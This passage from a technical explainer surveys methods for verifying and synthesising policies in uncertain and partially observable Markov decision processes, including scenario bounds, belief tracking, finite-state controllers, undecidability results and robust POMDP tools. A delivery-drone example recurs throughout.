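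The same bound holds if the operator chooses the threshold after seeing the 100 results and sets it to the worst one. With 95 percent confidence, the system will perform below this guaranteed level in at most 3 percent of new environments. Deriving guarantees from a finite sample of possible conditions is called the scenario approach.

If the threshold is fixed and some environments fail, Badings and colleagues use a more cautious formula. When 20 of 100 sampled environments fail, it gives 90 percent confidence that at least 65 percent of environments satisfy the specification. Because each environment either passes or fails, a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound also applies, and it gives a tighter bound of about 74 percent at the same confidence.

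Their main example is a drone that carries a parcel across a valley, in a model with about 10,000 states and 900 random parameters for the weather. The drone must deliver the parcel with a probability of at least 0.9. From 5,000 samples, they concluded with 99.99 percent confidence that the drone can meet this requirement on at least 90.6 percent of days if all wind directions are equally likely. If one direction is more likely, the figure drops to about 77 percent. The analysis took less than ten minutes.

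These percentages assume that the drone observes the weather each morning and computes a new policy for it, so they do not imply that any single policy works on 90.6 percent of days. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) addresses the harder problem of finding a single policy by computing one that is robust to every environment in a finite sample.

### One policy for environments nobody has seen

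The simple bound requires a policy chosen independently of the 100 test environments. A policy tuned on those environments might pass them all by fitting their peculiarities. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* avoids this by using one group of sampled environments to compute the policy and a separate group to verify it. It also drops the assumption that the analyst knows each sampled environment's transition probabilities. The analyst sees only recorded runs, builds an interval MDP for each environment in the verification group, and uses it to compute a lower bound on the policy's performance there.

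The guarantee now has to allow for the possibility that the sampled environments are unrepresentative and that some of the lower bounds are wrong. The experiments usually used 300 verification environments, each bound was wrong with probability at most 0.0001, and the total permitted error was 0.01. Requiring all 300 bounds to be right would not work, because 0.9999^300 is only about 0.97, below the required 0.99. The proof therefore allows a few bounds to be wrong and counts those environments as failures, which makes the risk bound slightly larger but uses far less of the permitted error.

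For a drone model with 4,096 states, the method certified a delivery probability of at least 0.71, with at most a 2.7 percent risk of a lower probability in a new environment. If the 300 environments had been fully known, the simple bound would have limited this risk to 1.5 percent at the same confidence. When the policy was tested in 1,000 new environments, its delivery probability was below 0.71 in 0.3 percent of them.

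A user can raise the guaranteed performance by ignoring the worst few environments and accepting more risk. Leaving out the worst five raises the risk bound to 5.2 percent, and leaving out ten raises it to 7.5 percent. The theorem applies when the number left out is chosen in advance, so a user who tries several numbers and keeps the best result has to divide the permitted error among them.

The guarantee holds however the policy was found, but the policy's quality depends on how training uses the structure. One approach merges the training environments into a single interval MDP, taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound for each transition. This worked well for the drone but badly on a chain of seven states, where one action moves forward with probability p, the other with probability 1 − p, and every failure sends the system back to the start. Merging the intervals discards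 the information that one action is good when the other is bad. The resulting policy needed 485 steps on average in its worst environment, whereas a policy from reinforcement learning needed 127. Choosing between the actions by a fair coin toss at every step takes 126 steps on average for any p, so the learned policy was apparently very close to random choice.

The 2.7 percent risk is the proportion of environments in which the policy's probability of delivery may fall below 0.71. In the other environments, the drone may still fail on up to 29 percent of flights. Averaged over all environments, the guaranteed probability of delivery is at least 0.973 × 0.71, or about 0.69.

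The guarantee covers only new environments drawn from the same distribution as the samples. A hundred consecutive summer days are not a hundred independent samples of a year's weather, and no number of summer days can provide data about winter. The experiments also used up to a million runs in each of 600 environments, which is feasible only in simulation. The simulator's designer then chooses the distribution, and the 2.7 percent applies to real weather only if that distribution matches it.

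## What changes when the system cannot see its own situation?

So far, the drone's policy has had access to the current state. A real drone has only sensor readings. These can be wrong, and two states that require different actions may produce the same reading.

Suppose the short route's success rate of 0.92 is an average over gusty weather, which occurs with probability 0.3, and calm weather. The short route succeeds with probability 0.98 in calm air and 0.78 in gusts, and 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.92. The wind does not affect the long route, which still succeeds with probability 0.9025. A drone that could detect the wind perfectly would take the short route in calm air and the long route in gusts, and would deliver with probability 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.957. The drone in this example has a wind sensor that is right only 80 percent of the time.

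The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has an MDP, a set of observations, and a function that assigns an observation to each state. A policy may use only the observations and its own past actions, so it must treat two histories alike if they contain the same observations and actions. To model a noisy sensor, the modeller includes the reading in the state. Before take-off, the drone can be in four states, one for each combination of actual wind and reading. The two states with a "calm" reading share one observation, and the two with a "gusty" reading share another.

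### From a reading to a belief

A belief is a probability distribution over the states the system might be in, given its history. If the system has belief b, takes action a and observes z, its new belief in each state s′ that produces z is

b′(s′) = [ sum over states s of b(s) × P(s, a, s′) ] / [ probability of observing z after taking a in b ]

and its belief in every other state is 0. The numerator is the probability of arriving in s′, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, applied once per step.

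The drone is in calm air and gets a calm reading with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. It is in gusts and gets a calm reading with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A calm reading therefore lowers the belief in gusts from 0.3 to 0.06/0.62 = 0.097, and a gusty reading raises it to 0.24/0.38 = 0.632.

If the drone's belief that there are gusts is g, the short route succeeds with probability 0.98 − 0.2g, which is better than the long route when g is below about 0.39. The drone should therefore take the long route after a gusty reading and the short route after a calm one, when the short route succeeds with probability 0.961. Its overall probability of delivery is 0.62 × 0.961 + 0.38 × 0.9025 = 0.939. The sensor thus gives about half the improvement that perfect sight would, if its accuracy really is 80 percent.

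The belief contains everything in the history that matters for future decisions, so an optimal policy can depend on the belief alone. This turns the POMDP into a fully observable MDP, called the belief MDP, whose states are beliefs. Value iteration would solve the belief MDP if it had finitely many states, but it often has infinitely many.

### How much memory a policy needs

Suppose the drone can wait on the ground and take more readings without penalty, while the wind stays the same and the sensor's errors are independent. Each gusty reading multiplies the odds of gusts by four, and each calm reading divides them by four. The belief therefore depends only on the difference between the number of gusty readings and the number of calm ones. This difference can grow without limit, so infinitely many beliefs are possible.

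A simple policy waits until one kind of reading is ahead by k and then chooses the matching route. The drone can carry out this policy with a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the action and the next node. Here, the current node records which kind of reading is ahead and by how much.

| Lead required | Memory nodes | Probability of delivery |
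|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.939 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.955 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.956 |

More memory always helps a policy get closer to the 0.957 possible with perfect sight, but no policy reaches it, because any finite number of readings leaves some doubt and a drone that waits forever never makes its delivery. This problem therefore has no best policy, only better ones that need more and more memory. In other POMDPs, a best policy exists but depends on the full history.

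When a system cannot see its full state, its chance of reaching a target can fall, and memory can recover part of the loss. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with nine states. A policy that sees the state reaches the target with probability 1, while the best memoryless policy based on observations reaches it with probability 0.58. An observation-based policy with memory can achieve 0.65 but not 0.7.

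Randomness can replace some of the memory. Badings and colleagues describe an agent that needs opposite actions in two states that look the same. It may never reach its goal if it always takes the same action, but if it tosses a coin at every step, it eventually gets there with probability 1.

A finite-state controller is much easier to verify than to find. Combining it with the POMDP gives a Markov chain whose states are pairs of a POMDP state and a memory node. A model checker can compute the chain's success probability in polynomial time.

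### What undecidability rules out

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy succeeds with probability above the threshold. They adapted an earlier result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of symbols and jump at random between states. The earlier result is that no algorithm can always decide whether such a machine accepts some string with probability above a given threshold.

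The connection is clearest in a POMDP whose observations reveal nothing. A policy is then a sequence of actions fixed in advance, and each action corresponds to a symbol in the string. The sequence can be any length, so a program that tries sequences one after another may run forever without determining whether a longer one would succeed.

The theorem applies to the general problem, with no limit on time or memory. If there is a deadline, the number of possible histories is finite and the problem is decidable. The problem is also decidable if the policy may use only a fixed amount of memory, although the best such policy may be worse than one with more memory. Even with no memory, finding the best randomised policy is NP-hard, according to Badings and colleagues. Some POMDPs, including all those that never return to an earlier state, have a finite belief MDP and can be solved exactly if that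 MDP is small enough.

Part of the general problem also remains solvable. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that if any policy avoids bad states forever with a probability above a given threshold, some finite-state controller does too. A belief is secure if some policy starting from it can avoid bad states forever with probability 1. A single finite-state controller can stay safe starting from any secure belief, and a system that stays safe forever is certain to reach a secure belief at some point. So if a policy stays safe with a probability above the threshold, its probability of reaching a secure belief within some finite number of steps d is also above the threshold. A finite-state controller can copy the policy for up to d steps and switch to the safe controller as soon as it reaches a secure belief.

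A program can therefore list all finite-state controllers and verify them one after another until it finds one that works. But if none works, the program never stops, and its user cannot tell whether to keep waiting. The same enumeration also works when the goal is to reach a target. If the waiting drone had to deliver with a probability above 0.955, the program would stop no later than the five-node controller.

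### Bounding the best probability from both sides

Since no algorithm can solve every POMDP exactly, tools compute a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable probability and try to narrow the gap between them. Bork and colleagues developed a method for the upper bound, based on a 1991 construction by William Lovejoy. Their method selects a finite grid of beliefs and replaces every other belief with a random choice among nearby grid beliefs, weighted so that they average to the original. This in effect gives the system extra information about its state, which cannot lower the best achievable probability, so solving the finite MDP on the grid gives a valid upper bound.

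For the drone with a single reading, the coarsest grid has two beliefs about the wind, certainly calm and certainly gusty. Replacing the drone's belief with a random choice between them is equivalent to telling it whether the wind is calm or gusty, so the upper bound is 0.957. Adding a third belief, that calm and gusty are equally likely, lowers the bound to 0.941, close to the true value of 0.939.

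The program starts with a coarse grid and refines it where beliefs are far from their nearest grid points. It can also stop exploring at beliefs that seem unimportant and assume full observability from there on, which keeps the upper bound valid.

The lower bound comes from an actual policy. Storm explores part of the belief MDP and follows a fixed finite-state controller beyond it (*Search and Explore*, Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023). It computes the controller's success probability from each state once, then averages these probabilities, weighted by the belief at which exploration stopped. If the drone's exploration stops right after the reading and the controller always takes the short route, the lower bound is 0.92. If Storm may also choose a controller that always takes the long route, it picks the better one for each reading and the bound rises to 0.939. According to *Tools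 at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), PRISM and Storm both use a belief grid for upper bounds, but Storm can vary the grid's resolution between observations and constructs it only where needed.

The difficulty of a POMDP depends little on its size. The table gives some results from Bork and colleagues, who allowed up to 32 GB of memory.

| Model | States | Best probability with full sight | Best probability from observations |
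|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with uncertain movement | 17 | 1 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Rover that must refuel, small | 208 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Rover that must refuel, larger | 470 | 0.99 | 0.45–0.58 |
| Drone avoiding a moving obstacle | 1,226 | 0.98 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Privacy protocol | about 70,000 | 1 | 0.2 |

The refinement program ran out of memory on the 17-state grid before the bounds met. On the protocol, Storm found the exact answer in under nine seconds because the belief MDP is finite, with only about 20,000 states. The grid method did badly on the protocol, where its upper bound was still 0.94 after half an hour.

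The protocol also illustrates why verification needs upper bounds. The policy here is the strategy of an adversary trying to discover a secret. In an ordinary MDP, the adversary sees the full state and succeeds with probability 1. In the POMDP, it is limited to observations and succeeds with probability at most 0.2, however much memory it has.

### Searching through small controllers

Belief exploration can produce enormous policies, since each explored belief becomes a memory node. The tool PAYNT instead searches for small finite-state controllers. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) describes two nested stages. The outer stage chooses a set of candidate controllers, and the inner stage searches that set.

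PAYNT evaluates whole sets of candidate controllers at once instead of checking each one. For each set, it builds an MDP that can imitate any of the controllers and switch between them at every step. No controller in the set can do better than the best policy for this MDP. If that policy is worse than a controller PAYNT has already found, PAYNT can discard the entire set. Otherwise, it splits the set and repeats the test.

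The drone with one reading and one memory node has four possible controllers, because each of the two possible readings can lead to either route. Suppose PAYNT has already found the controller that always takes the short route, with a value of 0.92. It next considers the two controllers that take the long route after a calm reading. The MDP for this pair allows either route after a gusty reading, and even allows the choice to depend on the actual wind, but its best value is only 0.913. PAYNT can therefore rule out both controllers with one calculation.

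In an example from the 2023 paper, PAYNT found the best three-node controller among about 20 billion candidates. It used 545 model-checking runs, finding the controller within the first 105 and using the rest to prove that no other candidate was better. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Letting the next observation influence the memory update can make controllers smaller, but enlarges the search. For one problem, the controller needs only two nodes with this feature and at least four without it.

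The controllers in these examples are deterministic. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) showed that finding a randomised controller is equivalent to choosing the parameters of a parametric Markov chain, where the probability of taking each action at each node is a parameter. The same kind of model represented unknown crash rates, but here the designer chooses the values.

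Andriushchenko and colleagues combined the two approaches in a tool called SAYNT. By default, it alternates between 60 seconds of controller search and 10 seconds of belief exploration. Storm falls back on PAYNT's controllers at beliefs where exploration stops. SAYNT also uses Storm's policy to choose which actions PAYNT should try first and to estimate how much memory each observation may need. In the example with 20 billion candidates, a policy from belief exploration cut the number of model-checking runs by a factor of ten.

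The table shows the best results found within 15 minutes. Results for the first model are the expected number of steps to the target, so lower is better, and results for the other two are the probability of success.

| Model | States | Storm | PAYNT | SAYNT | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes | 2,741 | 18,870 | 8,223 | 4,805 | at least 4,805 |
| Drone avoiding obstacles | about 13,000 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.96 | at most 0.99 |
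| Rover that must refuel | 6,834 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.24 | at most 0.99 |

SAYNT solved the first model optimally, although Andriushchenko and colleagues built that model to challenge both older tools. On the refuelling rover, it improved on them but showed only that the best achievable probability lies between 0.24 and 0.99. SAYNT also needed only a quarter to a third of Storm's memory. On a model in which a rover collects rocks, it took 235 seconds to find a policy as good as the one Storm found in 15. In a preliminary comparison, SARSOP, a planner from robotics, did better than SAYNT on most problems with ordinary discounting, for which SAYNT was not designed.

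A user may also have to accept a worse controller to get a smaller one. SAYNT's best controller for the obstacle-avoiding drone needs at least 140,000 table entries, while its most compact one needs 6,400 but succeeds with probability 0.90 instead of 0.96.

### Learning a controller from a planner

Many robots use online planners, which simulate possible futures from the current history and choose each action just before it is needed. These planners can handle large problems, but nobody can verify their policy in advance because they compute it one action at a time as the robot runs. CPLUS, a framework by Chakraborty and colleagues, turns the planner's choices into a finite-state controller. It adapts L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown finite-state machine through questions.

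CPLUS uses two oracles, or sources of answers. The first is the planner DESPOT, which returns an action for a given history. CPLUS builds a controller from these answers, assigning histories to the same memory node if DESPOT responds in the same way to what follows them. The second oracle is Storm, which verifies the controller. CPLUS stops if the controller meets the specification. Otherwise, Storm returns a set of paths that lead to bad states and whose combined probability is too high. CPLUS then looks for a point on these paths where the controller and DESPOT choose different actions, refines the controller there and verifies it again.

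A robot on a four-by-three grid sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The robot must stay safe forever with probability above 0.7. CPLUS's first controller always moves right. Storm finds that four successful moves in a row, which happen with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, take the robot off the grid. The planner would have turned instead of making the fourth move. The second controller has four nodes, moves right three times and then goes back and forth between two safe cells. It stays safe with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so CPLUS returns it.

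Any controller that CPLUS returns is correct, even if the planner's answers were poor, because Storm has checked it. But CPLUS may never return one, although it is certain to if the planner's own policy needs only finite memory and meets the specification with a small margin. Users can rarely check this condition beforehand. The planner, DESPOT, maximises a discounted reward. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiments, a crash 50 steps ahead counts only 8 percent as much as an immediate one, so the planner may neglect distant dangers.

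The experiments compared CPLUS with Storm and PAYNT, usually with a limit of ten minutes, and each tool did badly on some problems:

- In a hallway with 154 states, a robot that cannot tell the cells apart has to move right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a controller with 53 nodes in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none. Storm took one second.
- On random 20 by 20 grids with holes, PAYNT found a memoryless policy that stayed safe with a probability above 0.5 in four out of five cases, each within about 0.01 seconds. CPLUS succeeded in none. Storm explored about three million beliefs per grid, but its lower bound stayed at 0 because it had no safe fallback where exploration stopped.
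- In a card game with 356 states and 14 observations, a player has to guess which of five cards appears twice in the deck. Storm found a policy that wins with probability 0.51, but neither CPLUS nor PAYNT found one that wins with a probability above 0.5.

CPLUS handles problems that need many memory nodes better than PAYNT does, but it slows down as the number of observations grows because it has to query the planner for each one. Using Storm's policy instead of DESPOT for these queries made CPLUS faster on problems where Storm worked well. On the hallway problem, the time fell from 139 seconds to 23. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend running several tools on the same problem because no single tool is best on every problem.

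### Extracting a controller from a neural network

All these methods become slow on models with hundreds of thousands of states, at least when many beliefs are reachable. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using simulated runs instead of the full model. The policy is usually a recurrent neural network, which encodes the past as a list of real numbers. The list can take infinitely many values, so a model checker cannot compute the network's success probability exactly.

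Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present a framework called LEXPOP that works in three steps:

1. Train a recurrent network in a simulator built from the POMDP. This took about 23 minutes per model.
2. Record the network's behaviour and extract a finite-state controller that imitates it, which took two to eight minutes.
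3. Verify the controller with Storm.

LEXPOP has two methods for extracting a controller from the network. Alergia, an existing algorithm, arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches after which the network behaves in statistically similar ways. The new method trains a second network whose memory can hold only one of a fixed number of nodes, then records what this network does for each combination of node and observation. With unlimited data, Alergia converges to an exact copy of the original policy if that policy needs only finite memory. The new method lacks this guarantee, but it lets the user choose the controller's size and often works better in practice.

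Hudák and colleagues compared LEXPOP with SAYNT, giving each about half an hour per model. The table shows results for six of their seven models, with the new extraction method. The last three values are probabilities of success, and higher is better throughout. LEXPOP's figures are averages over the middle half of ten runs.

| Model | States | SAYNT | LEXPOP's network (estimated) | LEXPOP's controller (verified) |
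|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| Collecting rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| Network | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

LEXPOP clearly outperformed SAYNT on the large models, where SAYNT mostly returned an initial memoryless policy that it could not improve. LEXPOP was clearly worse at collecting rocks. The extracted controllers had only three nodes but performed almost as well as the networks, which suggests that these problems need less memory than their size implies. These results do not show whether the controllers are close to optimal, because LEXPOP provides no upper bound.

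Chakraborty and colleagues write that controllers extracted from recurrent networks have no formal guarantees. This is true of extraction alone, since nothing ensures that the controller behaves like the network. LEXPOP's guarantee comes from the third step and applies only to the controller. The network's 0.61 on the drone model is an estimate from simulation, and a single estimate from 512 runs would have a margin of error of about 0.04. The controller's 0.58 has no sampling error, but like every result in this section, it assumes that the POMDP is accurate.

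A second version of LEXPOP weakens that assumption. It takes a hidden-model POMDP, which is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations, and looks for one controller that performs well even in the model where it does worst. LEXPOP trains a network on a few of the models and extracts a controller from it. PAYNT then searches the whole set for the model in which that controller does worst, and LEXPOP adds this model to the training set before the next round.

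Hudák and colleagues compared LEXPOP with RFPG, a method that repeatedly adjusts a controller's probabilities to improve its performance in the model where it performs worst. RFPG was better on the two smallest problems, which have 86 and 380 states. On a drone problem with 44,000 states and 3,200 possible models, LEXPOP's controllers had an average worst-case success probability of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for RFPG. Part of this gap arose because RFPG was so slow on the drone problem that they had to limit it to a single memory node.

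Adding the worst models to the training set was essential on the drone problem. When the program added random models instead, training became unstable and the controllers' worst-case performance was much lower. Extraction also lost more performance than it did with a single POMDP, because the memory has to keep track of both the hidden state and clues about which model is the true one. On a problem with 45,000 states and 7,056 models, the gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. A version of the extraction network without the memory limit matched the original network, so the limit caused the loss.

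## What can be guaranteed when both the state and the model are uncertain?

The wind sensor raised the drone's probability of delivery to 0.939, assuming its readings are right exactly 80 percent of the time. In practice, the operator would have to estimate this accuracy and might know only that it lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The drone then has to act without seeing its full state and with an uncertain model.

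A robust POMDP represents uncertainty about both the state and the model. It has the states, actions and observations of a POMDP, but replaces the exact transition probabilities, observation probabilities or both with an uncertainty set.

Bayes' rule now gives a range of beliefs instead of a single one. After one calm reading, the drone's belief in gusts is 0.03/0.66 = 0.045 if the sensor's accuracy is 0.9 and 0.09/0.58 = 0.155 if it is 0.7. After one gusty reading, the belief is between 0.5 and 0.79. The short route is better whenever the belief is below about 0.39, so the drone should take it after a calm reading and avoid it after a gusty one, whatever the accuracy is. With accuracy q, the drone then delivers with probability 0.86575 + 0.091q, which is lowest at q = 0.7. The guaranteed delivery probability is therefore 0.929, which is better than the 0.92 from ignoring the sensor.

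### What nature may see and when it must commit

Here nature, the imaginary opponent that picks the worst model, chooses only the sensor's accuracy. If the drone takes a second reading, its belief depends on whether nature can change the accuracy between readings. Suppose the first reading is calm and the second is gusty. If both have the same accuracy, they cancel out and the belief in gusts returns to 0.3, whatever the accuracy is. If the accuracy can change, the belief may be as low as 0.10 (0.9 for the first reading and 0.7 for the second) or as high as 0.62 (the reverse). This range includes 0.39, so the drone can no longer tell which route is better.

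*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) calls this property stickiness and illustrates it with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so nature must choose it once, at the start. Wind keeps changing, so nature may choose again at every step. Some cases fall in between. For example, a city might try out several positions for the monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones before settling on one.

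Stickiness does not affect the robust value of an (s, a)-rectangular robust MDP, but Bovy and colleagues proved that it can affect the robust value of a robust POMDP, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. This is because a POMDP policy generally needs memory, which nature can exploit.

Suppose the drone has to pass a tower, and turbulence it cannot detect blocks the left side with probability p and the right side otherwise. The operator knows only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The controller goes left if the parcel number is odd and right if it is even, which are equally likely. If p is fixed in advance, the drone gets past half the time, whatever p is. But if nature can see the parcel number before choosing p, it blocks the left side with probability 0.9 for odd numbers and the right side with probability 0.9 for even ones, so the drone gets past only one time in ten. If nature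 chooses p after the parcel number is set but cannot see the number, the drone again gets past half the time.

This drone could avoid the loss by deciding with a coin toss at the tower, but in other models no policy can avoid it entirely. In a small example by Bovy and colleagues, the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ if nature must commit at the start and 65½ if it need not. The order of moves can matter much more. In another of their examples, the best guarantee is 150 if nature moves first and 30 if it chooses after seeing the agent's action. That model is fully observable and non-rectangular, so the gap has the same cause as in the earlier coin-toss example.

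Papers often leave these rules implicit. Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier methods and found that four let nature change its choice and see the latest action, while two make it commit first. One of the four is presented for a fixed model but solves the problem as if the model could change. Two methods can therefore give different but correct guarantees for what looks like the same robust POMDP.

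An operator who is unsure which rules apply can assume the ones that give nature the most power. The resulting guarantee also holds if nature is weaker, although it may be lower than necessary.

### A short list of candidate models

Sometimes the uncertainty is between a few distinct possibilities. Suppose a technician may have installed the wind sensor backwards, so that its accuracy is either 0.8 or 0.2. If the drone follows the reading, it delivers with probability 0.939 in the first case and 0.884 in the second. Doing the opposite swaps the two numbers. With a single reading, the best guaranteed probability of delivery is 0.92, which the drone gets by ignoring the sensor and taking the short route.

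A hidden-model POMDP, also called a multi-environment POMDP, represents such a list of candidate models. One of them is true throughout, but the agent doesn't know which. If the drone first takes many readings indoors, where the air is certainly calm, it can become almost certain whether the sensor is backwards and raise its guarantee to nearly 0.939. A method that allows the true model to change at every step would miss this improvement, because the sensor could then reverse just before take-off. For this reason, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, consider existing methods for robust POMDPs unsuitable or too conservative for such problems.

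One motivating case is the protection of endangered birds, where experts disagree about the model and nobody has grounds to prefer one expert to another. Making the identity of the true model part of the hidden state gives a single POMDP with known probabilities, except that nature chooses the initial belief. The agent can then learn about the model the same way it learns about the rest of the state.

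### What an algorithm can decide

The general threshold problem is undecidable for ordinary POMDPs and therefore for robust POMDPs, which include them as a special case. But some questions about robust POMDPs can be solved algorithmically. To find out which, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) proved in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that robust POMDPs are equivalent to partially observable stochastic games, in which two players and chance determine what happens and each player has only its own observations. The equivalence covers (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty sets with finitely many corners, including intervals. Nature sees the agent's latest action and may choose new probabilities from these sets at every step.

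A robust POMDP is fairly simple to turn into a game. After the agent takes action a in state s, the game moves to an extra state where the opponent picks a corner of the uncertainty set for s and a. The opponent can produce any distribution in the set by randomising between corners.

The other direction is harder. In the game, the opponent gets a new observation after the agent's move and before its own. In a robust POMDP, nature has to choose immediately after the agent acts. Latha and colleagues add a dummy state, with only one available action, before each of the opponent's states. Nature gets the observation there, and its choice of a distribution for the dummy action replaces the opponent's move. Both translations take polynomial time, so known results about games carry over to robust POMDPs:

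| Can the agent guarantee success... | Staying safe forever | Reaching a target |
|---|---|---|
| in every possible run? | exponential time | exponential time |
| with probability 1? | exponential time | exponential time if nature sees the full state, otherwise open |
| with probability as close to 1 as desired? | exponential time | undecidable |
| with at least a given probability? | undecidable | undecidable |

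"Exponential time" means that an algorithm exists, but every algorithm needs exponential time on the hardest inputs. In robust MDPs, the first three questions take linear time for both requirements. The fourth is decidable, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. These running times are for inputs that list every corner of the uncertainty set, and an interval model with many next states per action can have exponentially many corners.

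Guaranteeing safety in every possible run is easier than guaranteeing it with at least a given probability, because the exact probabilities don't matter. The agent only has to track the set of states it might be in. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets, but it can have infinitely many beliefs. For the drone that waits for more readings, the belief in gusts can take infinitely many values, but calm and gusty air both always remain possible, so there is only one set to track.

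An algorithm can therefore discard every set that contains a bad state, then discard every set from which each action could lead to a discarded set, repeating the second step until nothing changes. If the initial set survives, the agent can stay safe in every possible run. Requiring safety only with probability 1 gives the same answer, because a run that ends in a bad state does so after finitely many steps and so has a positive probability. The answers can differ when the agent must reach a target. For example, a coin tossed forever shows heads at some point with probability 1, even though an endless run of tails is possible.

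This is little help to the drone's operator, because both routes can end in a crash and no policy is safe in every run. The operator needs to know whether a policy can meet a probability threshold. That problem is undecidable in general, although the drone's model is small enough to solve by hand. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that, with a deadline, the problem for a finite set of candidate models is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The same is true for a single POMDP with a deadline.

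### The worst case of a fixed controller

Even when no algorithm can find the best policy, it is possible to compute a sound bound on the performance of a given finite-state controller. As with an ordinary POMDP, combining the model and the controller gives a Markov chain, but here its transition probabilities are still uncertain. If each probability is known to lie in an interval, robust value iteration finds the worst case by sorting successor states by value, as in an interval MDP.

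The bound can be too pessimistic because nature may choose different probabilities for the same state when the controller is in different memory nodes. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the bound is never too optimistic. For the controller that remembers the parcel number, the calculation gives a 0.1 probability of passing the tower, even if the true p is fixed and the real probability is 0.5. For the controller that follows one wind reading, it gives exactly 0.929.

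The same calculation can be run in reverse when nobody knows how inaccurate a sensor might become. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) starts with a controller and a required performance, and computes the largest sensor error the controller can tolerate. Allowing a larger error never improves the worst case, so the algorithm can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Suppose the drone must do at least as well with its sensor as without one, which means a delivery probability of at least 0.92. An error of 0.1 around the assumed accuracy of 0.8 passes with 0.929, an error of 0.3 fails with 0.911, and an error of 0.2 just passes with 0.9204. The limit is about 0.204, so the sensor is worth using if it is right at least 60 percent of the time.

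If the error can change over time, this calculation takes polynomial time. If the error is fixed, the calculation is harder because the same probabilities must apply at every memory node, and the algorithm may need exponential time. Kraske and colleagues report that their implementations, which use near-optimal approximations of the worst case, handle models with tens of thousands of states.

### Searching for a robust controller

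Finding a good controller is harder than evaluating one. Suilen and colleagues used convex optimisation to search for controllers in 2020, and Cubuktepe and colleagues developed the approach further in 2021. The designer fixes the number of memory nodes, and the method computes the probabilities of the controller's actions. The exact problem isn't convex because it multiplies these probabilities by the unknown values of later states, so the method solves a convex approximation, updates the controller and repeats. This can end in a local optimum, where no small change improves the controller but a very different one might be better.

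Pessimistic iterative planning, the method of Galesloot and colleagues, alternates between the two sides of the game. One step computes a controller for a single POMDP in the uncertainty set, and the other finds a POMDP in which that controller does badly. Their program, rFSCNet, repeats the following steps up to 50 times:

1. Compute a quick approximate policy for the current POMDP and simulate 256 runs of it.
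2. Train a recurrent neural network to imitate the policy, then group the network's memory states into a small number of nodes to obtain a finite-state controller.
3. Compute the controller's worst case over the whole uncertainty set, and save the controller if it is the best so far.
4. Use a linear program to select a new POMDP that is bad for this controller, with the same probabilities at every memory node.

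The fourth step is a heuristic, so a new controller may be no better than the last one. The guarantee is still sound because it depends only on the third step.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the program on four problems in which each action adds 1 to the cost and a crash or other failure adds an extra 100. In the aircraft problem, the pilot's responsiveness and the probability that an intruding plane changes direction each lie between 0.6 and 0.8. In the three grid problems, a move may carry the agent further than intended with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. The table gives the median guaranteed cost over 20 runs (lower is better). The "full sight" column gives the lowest cost that can be guaranteed for an agent that sees the state, and no policy based on observations can guarantee a lower one.

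| Model | States | Full sight | Trained on one average model | Trained on pessimistic models | The same, with better grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 13,552 | 94.2 | 105.9 | 103.0 | 103.3 |
| Avoid | 10,225 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Evade | 4,261 | 31.2 | 36.6 | 38.0 | 37.6 |
| Intercept | 4,802 | 17.0 | 110.5 | 79.7 | 56.2 |

The fourth and fifth columns group memory states in the same way, so the difference between them is due to the pessimistic models. These models helped on two problems and hurt on the other two. The large gain was on Intercept, where the agent has to catch another robot before it escapes. The grouping method made almost as much difference there, and the remaining gap to 17.0 may come from limited sight, a poor controller or both. The quick policy that the network imitates assumes that the agent will see everything after one step. Under that assumption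 there is no benefit to gathering information, which Intercept requires.

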